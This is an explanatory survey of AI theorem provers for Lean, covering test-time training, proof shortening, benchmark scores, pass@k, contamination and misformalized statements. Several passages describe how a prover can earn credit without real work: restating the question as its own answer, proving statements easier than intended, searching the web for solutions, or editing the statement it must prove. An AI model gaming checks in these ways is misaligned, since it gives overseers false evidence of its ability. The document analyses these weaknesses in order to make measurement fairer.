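Lean can check a proof without a reference answer, so a prover can continue training on the problem it has to solve. AlphaProof does this for problems that a long search fails to solve. First, Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by 791 example pairs of problems and variants. Some variants are simpler or more general, while others are possible lemmas or steps of a proof. If the problem concerns all positive integers, one variant might cover only the even ones. Gemini then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of statements. A copy of AlphaProof then trains by reinforcement learning on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

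Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from PutnamBench that they had kept out of training.

| Average computation per problem | IMO problems | PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

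Training on variants solved about 15 percentage points more problems than the longest search, but used up to 1,000 times as much computation. Both methods gained about 4 to 6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Training on variants kept improving the score even with very large amounts of computation, but the results don't show how many problems search alone would have solved with 500 TPU-days. The gains varied by subject, and the final score was over 70% in algebra and number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

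AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 IMO this way, each after two to three days of training. Training at test time also raised Kimina-Prover's MiniF2F score from 87.7% with 1,024 attempts to 92.2%, although its developers did not disclose how much computation this took. In the table on shortening proofs, the model that trained on the test proofs did best with a single attempt. Such a score measures a training procedure rather than a fixed model, and someone with a new theorem would have to repeat the training.

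### What a small budget can do

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups. NanoProof, by Kripner and Straka, tests how much of the method works on a university budget. They trained its billion-parameter network from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on proof steps from Mathlib. This took 16.3 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors. Reinforcement learning on about 97,000 translated problems took another 45 hours on four AMD accelerators.

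NanoProof uses AlphaProof's search and a similar matchmaker, but its matchmaker rarely retries theorems that NanoProof has proved with a single tactic, since no shorter proof exists. Kripner and Straka estimated the total computation for several provers, but the figures are rough and the number of attempts per problem differs between provers.

| Prover | Floating-point operations | MiniF2F score |
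|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 50.8% |
| ABEL (2024) | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 41.3% |
| HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | 3.4 × 10²² | 41.0% |
| AlphaProof, with training on variants | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 99.6% |

NanoProof did better than the two older tree-search provers with about a seventh of the computation of one and a ninetieth of the other. AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation as NanoProof, or 42,000 times as much if we exclude translating problems, since NanoProof took its translated problems from a public dataset. NanoProof's results were also stable across three separate training runs, which scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the other half of MiniF2F.

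NanoProof's data, software and trained network are all public, so a small team can run the whole process and change any part of it. Kripner and Straka had the resources to isolate the effect of only one technique, which was forcing the model to propose tactics that start differently. This raised the score by 2 points when the search was short. NanoProof is not strong enough for IMO or PutnamBench problems. A group that mainly wants a good prover would do better to start from an existing language model, which avoids the cost of pretraining.

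### What the reward leaves out

With a binary reward, a clear proof of ten lines and a confusing one of a thousand lines get the same score. Provers therefore have no reason to leave out useless steps. During training, NanoProof found a proof with 30 tactics for a simple identity about complex numbers. Many of them rearranged terms or changed signs without bringing the proof closer to its end. A program that removes each tactic in turn and checks whether the rest still works reduced the proof to three:

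```lean
example (x : ℂ) :
    x ^ 2 + 49 = (x + 7 * Complex.I) * (x + -7 * Complex.I) := by
  rw [← sub_eq_zero]
  ring_nf
  norm_num
```

In one training run, the program shortened 59% of proofs with more than one tactic. NanoProof trains on the shortened versions so it doesn't learn the useless steps.

Like AlphaProof, NanoProof already had a reward that favours short proofs. Such a reward has limited effect because the search stops at the first proof it finds. The reward also counts only tactics, and a single tactic can contain a very long expression. The sample AlphaProof proofs that Hubert and colleagues published vary in readability. The proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO has two tactics. The first applies the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means, and the second finishes the calculation, so a mathematician can see the idea at once. But the proof for an integral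 from the 2016 Putnam is almost unreadable. It uses `and` as a variable name, packs long chains of theorems into single lines, and at one point separately considers the impossible case in which there are no real numbers.

Gu and colleagues trained a model that shortens a proof, takes the shortest valid result and tries again. Eight rounds cut the average length of Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs from 334 to 75 tokens on MiniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. Shortening also made 28% of the proofs at least 1.5 times as fast to check. When Gu and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2 use error messages to repair shortened proofs that no longer worked, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

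The same method could improve any quality that a program can measure, such as how long Lean takes to check a proof. The generality and usefulness that Mathlib's reviewers look for are harder to measure. A prover that trains on one theorem at a time gets no reward for a lemma that would help prove the next one.

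## Choosing a benchmark and reading its score

Lean's proof checking can be used to test a prover as well as to reward it during training. A benchmark is a set of formal statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, and a prover's score is usually the share of statements for which it finds a proof that Lean accepts. These scores are easy to misread because two provers with the same score may have used very different amounts of computation, and one may have been trained on the proofs.

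### The main benchmarks

The older benchmarks, MiniF2F (2021), ProofNet (2023) and PutnamBench (2024), consist of competition and textbook problems. FormalMATH (2025) mixes school and undergraduate problems. It is much larger than the others because language models wrote its statements and people then checked them.

Newer benchmarks are closer to the mathematics in Mathlib. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) is based on existing Lean proofs of nearly 100 classical theorems. A program turned each theorem, and the lemmas leading up to it, into separate problems. *ProofBench* (Vals AI, 2026) draws on textbooks and qualifying exams for graduate students. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues) mostly uses theorems notable enough to appear on Wikipedia. Contributors submit the problems in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, and the organizers review each one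 before adding it.

| Benchmark | Problems | Level | Who wrote the statements | Difficulty left in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 488 | School competitions | People | None: AlphaProof reached 99.6% |
| ProofNet | 371 | Undergraduate | People | Unclear: 37.1% in an older comparison |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Undergraduate competition | People | None: Aleph Prover solved all 672 |
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | School and undergraduate | Language models, checked by people | Unclear: 54.1% on a subset of 425 in an older comparison |
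| TheoremBench | 1,142 | Undergraduate and graduate | People, extracted by a program | Unclear: tests covered only small specialised provers |
| ProofBench | 200 | Undergraduate and graduate | Lean experts | None at the top: four systems reached 100% |
| Live Lean Triathlon | 110 | Undergraduate to research | Its developers | Yes, for the models tested |
| lean-eval | about 300 | Mostly graduate and research | Contributors | Some: the leader has solved 264 |

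The older comparison, by Pham and colleagues, also lists a score of 13% for PutnamBench. Provers have since reached 100% there, so the figures for ProofNet and FormalMATH probably understate what current systems can do.

A benchmark that the best systems have completed can still distinguish between weaker ones. NanoProof, the small university prover, solved about half of MiniF2F, so the benchmark can still measure improvements to it. By October 29, 2026, three Claude models and Aleph Prover had solved all 100 of ProofBench's private problems, and four other models had solved 99 each. ProofBench can't rank these eight systems, but it can distinguish between cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 89% at $0.17 per problem, and GPT-6 Luna solved 64% at $0.04.

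A model can score low for reasons other than weak mathematics. ProofBench gives a language model 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean code, and the model must submit its proof through a separate tool. DeepSeek V4 usually ran out of turns before submitting anything and scored only 16%, although Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct.

A benchmark can also be too hard to separate provers. Pham and colleagues gave four specialised provers 64 attempts at each main theorem in TheoremBench. Three of them, small versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, each proved 5.3% of the theorems. When the statements included useful earlier results as hypotheses, they proved 26.3%, 12.3% and 7.0% respectively. The percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, which would mean that each prover proved three at first. Only the version with hypotheses showed that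 DeepSeek's prover was better at using known results.

### PutnamBench, from 1 problem to 672

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas et al., 2024) shows the pace of progress more clearly than any other benchmark. Tsoukalas and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin announced it in July, after formalizing 640 problems by hand from Putnam exams going back to 1962. They tested several recent provers, which together solved one problem in Lean.

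| Date | Prover | Solved | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Several provers combined | 1 of 640 | various |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | various |
| Late 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 of 660 | $100 |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | a further $300 |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 | a further $1,000 |
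| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | a further $500 |

The total changed as the maintainers added problems, including those from new exams.

In March 2025, Tsoukalas gave four general-purpose models one attempt at each of the 657 problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Gemini 2.0 all scored zero. Their proofs often looked right but failed because of syntax errors, and some mixed Lean 3 with Lean 4. Tsoukalas expected that even an agent built on one of these models could take first place if it could use Lean's error messages to revise its proofs.

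Later systems worked roughly this way. For example, Apple researchers built Hilbert, which combined a general-purpose model with a specialised prover and split hard problems into lemmas. Part of the early difficulty therefore seems to have been writing valid Lean rather than working out the mathematics.

Aleph Prover is an agent that the company Logical Intelligence built mainly to verify software. Its first run solved 500 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) describes a second run on the 172 problems that remained after the 2025 exam added 12 to the benchmark. This run solved 137 of them, with a higher limit and more use of expensive models. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), a third run solved 31 of the last 35, at an average cost of $349 including the earlier failures. At that time, the best score by any other system was 581. A final run in August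 solved the last four.

The whole set cost $49,714, or about $74 per problem. The cheapest problem cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,469. On average, Aleph called Lean 2,538 times per problem, took about six hours and produced 924 lines of code. One problem needed 37,061 calls. The total bill rose by about $4,300 between January and August, so the last four problems cost over $1,000 each.

These figures include failed attempts, except those on 28 problems before their formal statements were corrected. Aleph found that these statements did not match the original problems, and the PutnamBench team accepted its corrections. Logical Intelligence counted only the cost after the correction for those 28, so the true total was somewhat higher.

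The perfect score shows that current methods can solve every problem in PutnamBench with a large enough budget. But the company changed the models between runs and spent more only on problems the models had already failed to solve, so the score doesn't measure one fixed system with one budget.

A PutnamBench score can also leave out part of the exam. Most Putnam problems require an answer, such as a number or a set, as well as a proof. In his own tests, Tsoukalas wrote the correct answer into the formal statement, so the provers only had to prove it. Letting the model supply the answer is harder to score fairly. Suppose a problem requires the solver to decide whether some statement is true. If the model can put any proposition in place of the answer, it can repeat the question, as in this version of an example from the discussion of the benchmark:

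```lean
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis

theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := Iff.rfl
```

Lean accepts the proof because both sides are the same statement, but the proof doesn't settle the Riemann hypothesis. A fair test must require an answer in a specific form, such as `True` or `False`.

### How pass@k works

Most papers on specialised provers report pass@k, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of k attempts. Pham and colleagues sample 64 proofs for each problem and calculate pass@k for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on by checking whether Lean accepts any of the first k proofs.

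This method ignores the later attempts when k is small, so the result depends partly on the order of the samples. A better estimator, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for tests of programming, uses all of them. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and Lean accepts c of them, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no accepted proof. Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 8 attempts and we want pass@4. There are 70 possible groups of 4 attempts, and 15 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

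The estimator is correct on average when attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt on each problem would therefore solve about 72% of the problems at pass@128 (1 − 0.99¹²⁸).

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@128 | pass@4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
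| 1 in 2 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 28% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 34% |

Pass@k suits theorem proving because Lean can identify a valid proof among the k attempts, but a high pass@128 doesn't mean a user can rely on the model's first attempt.

### Why different budgets can't be compared

A larger budget can change which prover looks better. Suppose one prover always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another has a 1 in 100 chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first scores 50% at any budget, and the second scores 1% at pass@1 and 72% at pass@128. If one paper reports the first prover's pass@1 and another reports the second's pass@128, the second prover looks much stronger, although it is far worse with one attempt.

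Goedel-Prover-V2 showed a milder version of this effect late in training, when its score rose for one attempt but fell for 32.

Scores are also hard to convert from one budget to another. In the discussion of Tsoukalas's announcement, the researcher Jason Rute said that his team's prover had improved roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, which means that each doubling of the time adds about the same number of percentage points. The mathematician Will Sawin replied that this can't continue forever, since no prover can solve more than 100% of the problems. A prover that improves quickly at first may level off before another does. With independent attempts, the curve of score against budget is an average of curves like the rows in the table, and its shape depends on how many problems of each difficulty the benchmark contains.

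Sawin's solution was to compare provers at the same amount of computation. Rute suggested that papers plot scores against the computation used, which would often need no new experiments.

The number of attempts is even less informative for agents. Logical Intelligence described the January result as one attempt per problem, even though some problems had been through three runs. In the third run alone, Aleph called Lean an average of 6,569 times for each problem it solved. Self-play Theorem Prover was limited to 4,096 complete proofs per problem, so its "pass@4096" could involve fewer calls to Lean than one of Aleph's attempts. The calls are also not equivalent, since an agent may use one to test a single lemma rather than a complete proof.

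Cost is often a better measure for agents, although prices change and a company may charge more or less than its computation costs. The o3-mini test on PutnamBench cost about $20 for all 657 problems, or 3 cents each. Aleph cost over 2,000 times as much per problem. The difference between their scores of zero and 672 therefore reflects the budget and the agent's tools as well as more than a year of improvement in models.

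Vals AI ran a rare direct test of how budget affects a score. It first ran Aleph Prover on ProofBench's 100 private problems with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, and Aleph solved 99. Aleph's developer said it had meant to set higher limits, so Vals AI repeated the test with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph solved all 100. The additional problem cost $113 and took 69 minutes, so only the cost limit had prevented Aleph from solving it before. Aleph had also failed that problem in three retries under the original limits. The larger budget made little difference to the score because Aleph had already solved nearly every problem.

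Even at equal spending, a comparison is unfair if the rules differ. Most models on ProofBench have no web access and must put the whole argument in one proof. Aleph Prover and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, are allowed to write separate lemmas. Aristotle could also search the web and used a newer version of Mathlib. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes ProofBench scores, leaves Aristotle out of its chart.

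### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall a proof instead of finding one, and Lean accepts a valid proof in either case. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how much contamination has raised a score.

Solutions to benchmark problems can leak into a model's training data in ordinary language or as Lean proofs. A Lean proof gives the model the full answer, while a solution in ordinary language gives it the mathematical idea but leaves it to write the Lean proof. Tsoukalas and his colleagues left Lean proofs out of PutnamBench to limit leaks of Lean proofs, but ordinary-language solutions to past Putnam exams were already public, and others have since published Lean proofs of Putnam problems. TheoremBench has a greater risk of contamination because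 its developers built it from existing Lean proofs.

An agent can also look up a solution during the test. In Vals AI's test, Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. It solved all of the other 40 and, judging from its total of 86, 46 of the 60. Aristotle probably searched more often when a problem was hard, so these numbers don't show how much the searches helped. Cao and colleagues block network access and version-control commands in their tests, which stops an agent from downloading someone else's proof.

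Keeping the problems private is another defence. Vals AI publishes 100 of its problems as examples and ranks models on the other 100. But a company has to receive the private problems when its model is tested, especially if the model runs only on the company's computers. The defence then depends on the company not training on them.

The safest problems are ones that didn't exist when the model was trained. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes such a test at the Putnam on December 6, 2025. An official proctor gave Axiom's staff the problems for each half of the exam after that half had begun. Axiom's agent, AxiomProver, proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other 4 afterwards.

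The results also show that problems can be hard for a prover in different ways than for people. One problem concerns the number of ways to arrange the integers from 1 to n so that they rise and fall in a given pattern. Axiom's mathematicians found a short argument that splits each arrangement at its largest or smallest number. AxiomProver used the same idea, but its Lean proof had 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes to generate. Nearly all the company's mathematicians failed to solve another problem, about divisibility in a rapidly growing sequence, but AxiomProver solved it in five hours.

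A new exam gives strong evidence against contamination, but only for systems tested at the time. The 12 problems soon became part of PutnamBench, and Axiom published its proofs on January 8, 2026. An exam also has few problems and is held only once a year, so it can't replace a larger benchmark for measuring gradual progress.

### Live Lean Triathlon

A live benchmark adds new problems on a schedule. Cao and colleagues plan to add 20 statements to Live Lean Triathlon every six months. They started with 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia and related lists. They looked for theorems that had no Lean proof online, and they restrict access to their own proofs.

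The name refers to three versions of each task. In the first, the prover receives only the formal statement. In the second, it also receives a series of lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. In the third, an ordinary-language proof replaces the lemmas. Comparing a prover's results on the three versions can show whether it has trouble finding the main idea, filling in the steps or translating an argument into Lean.

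Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40% from the statement alone and 70% with either kind of help. The Lean lemmas let it reach 70% faster and at a lower cost than the informal proof did. (The developers of FormalMATH had found that solutions in ordinary language could even lower a prover's score.)

The 40% limit may come from how soon Claude gave up. In Cao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked much more slowly, but without any help it eventually solved more problems than Claude did with the lemmas. This weakens their case for treating the 40% result as evidence of how limited provers are without guidance.

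The test was also small. A prover that solves 14 of 20 problems could plausibly have a success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85% on similar problems. Newer models have since superseded the Claude version tested, so the problems may be easier for current models than these scores suggest.

### lean-eval

The most demanding of these benchmarks is lean-eval, which is on the official Lean site. Its organizers want theorems that are hard to formalize but usually not open problems, preferably with a published proof in ordinary language. The statement should need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. The main rules, from the leaderboard and lean-eval's *Lean Eval*, are as follows:

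- A problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the solution. Readability and reuse don't affect the score.
- Solvers may use Mathlib and three outside libraries, including Lean Pool. They must include any other code they need in the submission.
- Solvers can let lean-eval publish an accepted proof after two months or keep it private. If the code is already public, they must choose publication.
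- Each participant can have at most four submissions in progress.

The rules don't limit the cost of finding a proof or the help people may give, so the leaderboard shows what teams can achieve with their systems rather than how models compare under equal conditions. Aristotle is also at a disadvantage because the organizer usually left out problems that Aristotle could solve in a single request.

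In the latest standings, which include submissions up to October 15, 2026, Axiom Math's prover leads with 264 solved problems, followed by a team called Humanfia with 262. The team is listed as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", but according to the leaderboard's notes, its recent proofs came from newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark appears to have 304 problems, which would put both teams above 85%.

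lean-eval's problem set has had to grow quickly. Cao and colleagues counted 60 problems when they compared benchmarks. An earlier copy of the leaderboard shows ByteDance's Seed Prover in first place with 45 problems solved, when the set apparently had 112. The organizers had hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the original problems at launch. Axiom submitted all 264 of its solutions within seven weeks.

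The solved problems range from the finite Ramsey theorem to the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. Solving one of these problems usually doesn't require discovering its proof. For example, Humanfia formalized John Pardon's 2013 theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. According to the team's notes on lean-eval, AI agents wrote the whole Lean proof, following Pardon's published argument. People built the software that directed the agents, prepared the starting material and chose which outside code the agents could use. The submission contained 5,271 Lean files, and the full check took 2 hours and 47 minutes on a machine with four processors.

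The published solutions will gradually make the older problems easier. A model can train on these solutions, and a solver can import proofs directly from Lean Pool. Lean Pool already has projects named after Brouwer and Schoenflies, whose theorems are both in the benchmark. A team that joins later may need much less new work to reach the same score, so the newest problems provide the fairest comparison.

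## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Benchmark scores are reliable only if each formal statement means the same as the original problem. Lean can't check this because it doesn't receive the original and ignores any ordinary-language description in the comments. A prover can therefore get full credit for an easier theorem than the author intended, or fail because the formal statement is false.

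### Zero, subtraction and division

Fermat's Last Theorem states that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version equivalent to this one in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) (Xena is Buzzard's blog):

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ¬ ∃ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n
```

The definition compiles, but the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. Adding the hypotheses that a, b and c are positive fixes the statement.

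If a mistake makes the formal statement false, no proof of it can compile, so a failed attempt to prove it may expose the mistake. Mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove are harder to notice because the proof still compiles.

Arithmetic can cause both kinds of mistake. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib assign values where ordinary mathematics has none:

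```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

The equation a − b + b = a holds in ordinary arithmetic, but it fails in Lean for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and the left side is therefore 3. Conversely, 1/(x − 1) = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but x = 1 solves it in Lean, where 1/0 is defined as 0.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote a program that looks for such traps. When it finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero, and issues a warning if it fails. They ran the program on five benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 statements in all. It issued 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Many of these are false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions.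 In 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong, but half of those concerned axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

### Mistakes in the original problem

Some misformalizations come from errors in the source. One ProverBench problem is to find the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x, which gives u² − 3x² = 1 and leads to the formula u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source swaps u and x in this formula. The Lean statement copies the error and also omits the definition of u, so u could be any integer.

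*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly about research problems, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The maintainers attribute misformalizations to mistakes in translation, missing details in the original, or errors in the original. They have fixed 291 misformalizations, at least 83% of which were translation mistakes. Formalizing a problem can also improve the original. Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978, about values of polynomials, showed that the question needed extra hypotheses, and the published version now includes them.

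### Over 300 corrections to MiniF2F

MiniF2F had been in use for four years when Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared its 488 problems with the original competition questions. They corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. Many others were too easy because they left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers.

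The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, has two versions. The simplified version keeps the answer in the statement if the original miniF2F did. The competition version follows the contest's wording, so the prover may have to find the answer or pick it from a list.

Ospanov and colleagues then tested the whole task a contestant would face. An autoformalizer translated each problem into Lean, and a prover tried to prove the translated statement. The table gives the scores of the best pair, Kimina's autoformalizer and a small version of Goedel-Prover-V2, on the 244 test problems.

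| Version of MiniF2F | All accepted proofs | Without proofs of greatly simplified problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, simplified | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition | 65.6% | 61.5% |

More than a third of the accepted proofs on the original benchmark were for statements much easier than the intended problems, compared with about 6% on the corrected versions.

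The errors also affect provers that start from the formal statement. After the corrections, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible. But its success rate on the 45 problems that had been simplified most fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and its overall score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. The overly easy statements had therefore raised its score more than the impossible ones had lowered it.

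Thirteen of the 244 problems in the original test set of MiniF2F, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, are impossible, so no prover could legitimately score above 94.7% on it. AlphaProof scored 99.6% on a different version. Google DeepMind had removed all known false statements from that version and made many others harder so that they matched the original questions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of MiniF2F and note that papers often don't identify the version used.

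Ospanov and colleagues also checked how well a language model can judge translations. With 128 attempts per problem, a model rated the Herald autoformalizer about 97% accurate, while Lean experts rated it about 66%. For Kimina's autoformalizer, the figures were 98% and about 89%. The ratings aren't quite comparable, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, while the model could apparently approve any of the 128. With a single attempt, the model was stricter than the experts. This suggests that much of the gap comes from giving an imperfect judge many chances to approve a bad translation, as also happens when developers filter large training sets.

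### Corrections to PutnamBench

The 28 statements that Aleph Prover corrected make up about 4% of PutnamBench, and their errors had remained even though many groups had tested provers on the benchmark for two years. Aleph could find the mistakes because it had access to both the English problem and the Lean statement. Logical Intelligence staff checked each correction by hand before the benchmark's maintainers accepted it. This outside approval matters because a prover that can change a statement could make its own task easier.

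### Rewording the problem

A good autoformalizer should produce equivalent statements from two descriptions of the same theorem. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, tested seven models with 60 rules for rewording problems without changing their meaning, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". A program tried to prove that the two Lean statements a model produced from each pair of wordings were equivalent. It succeeded for only 19% to 56% of the pairs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

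In most of the failures, at least one statement didn't compile, often because the model had invented a name such as `SimpleGroup` for what Mathlib calls `IsSimpleGroup`. When both statements compiled, they usually meant the same thing. An agent that can compile its code and search Mathlib would probably fix many of the compilation errors.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had seven models translate both a theorem and its proof. Rewording the input changed which model came first. ProofBridge, a model built for this task, led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 percentage points on the original wording of MiniF2F problems, but Gemini led on all four rewordings.

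Gui and colleagues also changed the meaning of some problems by editing one number or symbol in the statement. Among the outputs that a model judge could match to one version, Gemini had restored the original in 73% to 86%. ProofBridge kept the change in about 80% of such cases on MiniF2F. Some of the edited statements were false, and the prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have made the models more likely to undo the edits. Still, anyone formalizing a variant of a well-known problem should check that the model hasn't replaced it with the well-known version.

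### Statements that depend on new definitions

A Lean expert can read the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem and spot the mistake. This is much harder when the statement uses concepts that Mathlib lacks, because a mistake in any of their definitions can change the theorem's meaning. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to define the concepts involved.

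The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written mathematics, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from the library. According to the Xena post, about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

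Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a faulty definition that adds an extra group to the list, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true, and the proof would still compile.

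Software can reduce how much code people have to read. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites Lean Compass, a tool that leaves out definitions and lemmas used only in the proof. The main theorem of a project on Brownian motion depends on 227 items, and the tool selected 14 for review.

A mistake in a single definition can make a theorem trivial. Qiu and colleagues describe an example from FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem is about a sequence of random quantities, each with an expected value of zero given the information available beforehand. An early definition of these sequences also required that information to determine each quantity. A quantity that is known in advance and has an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to sequences of zeros. A contributor later fixed the definition.

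### Lean code for a different theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. In the Xena post, Buzzard estimates that the code for around 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suspects that it published the papers before some of the formalizations were complete.

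The formal statement can also differ from the intended one by a single condition. OpenAI's paper on hyperbolic groups requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, and the Lean statement leaves this out. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with a Lean proof would miss it.

### A valid theorem with an unchecked written proof

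Even if the Lean statement is exactly right, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof therefore doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. They start with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. It could have looked like this:

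```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

Lean can correctly accept a formal proof even when the written proof it was based on is wrong. The usual method makes this likely, because an agent revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process compares the result with the written argument. If the written proof contains an error, the agent has to find another way to get its code accepted.

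Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite speeds under an outside force. They found two places where the Lean proof differs from the paper:

- Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5, because they use a slightly different infinite sum.
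- The paper's bound (10.19) relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the operator and arrives at a different bound.

Neither example is an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim to have found one. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. The differences probably have a harmless explanation, since an agent tends to choose steps that are easier to prove from the existing library. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't rely on the Lean code for it and still has to check the written proof.

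The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes result has much better support. OpenAI took it from *Formal Conjectures*, where other people had written it before the proof existed, and changed only technical details such as notation.

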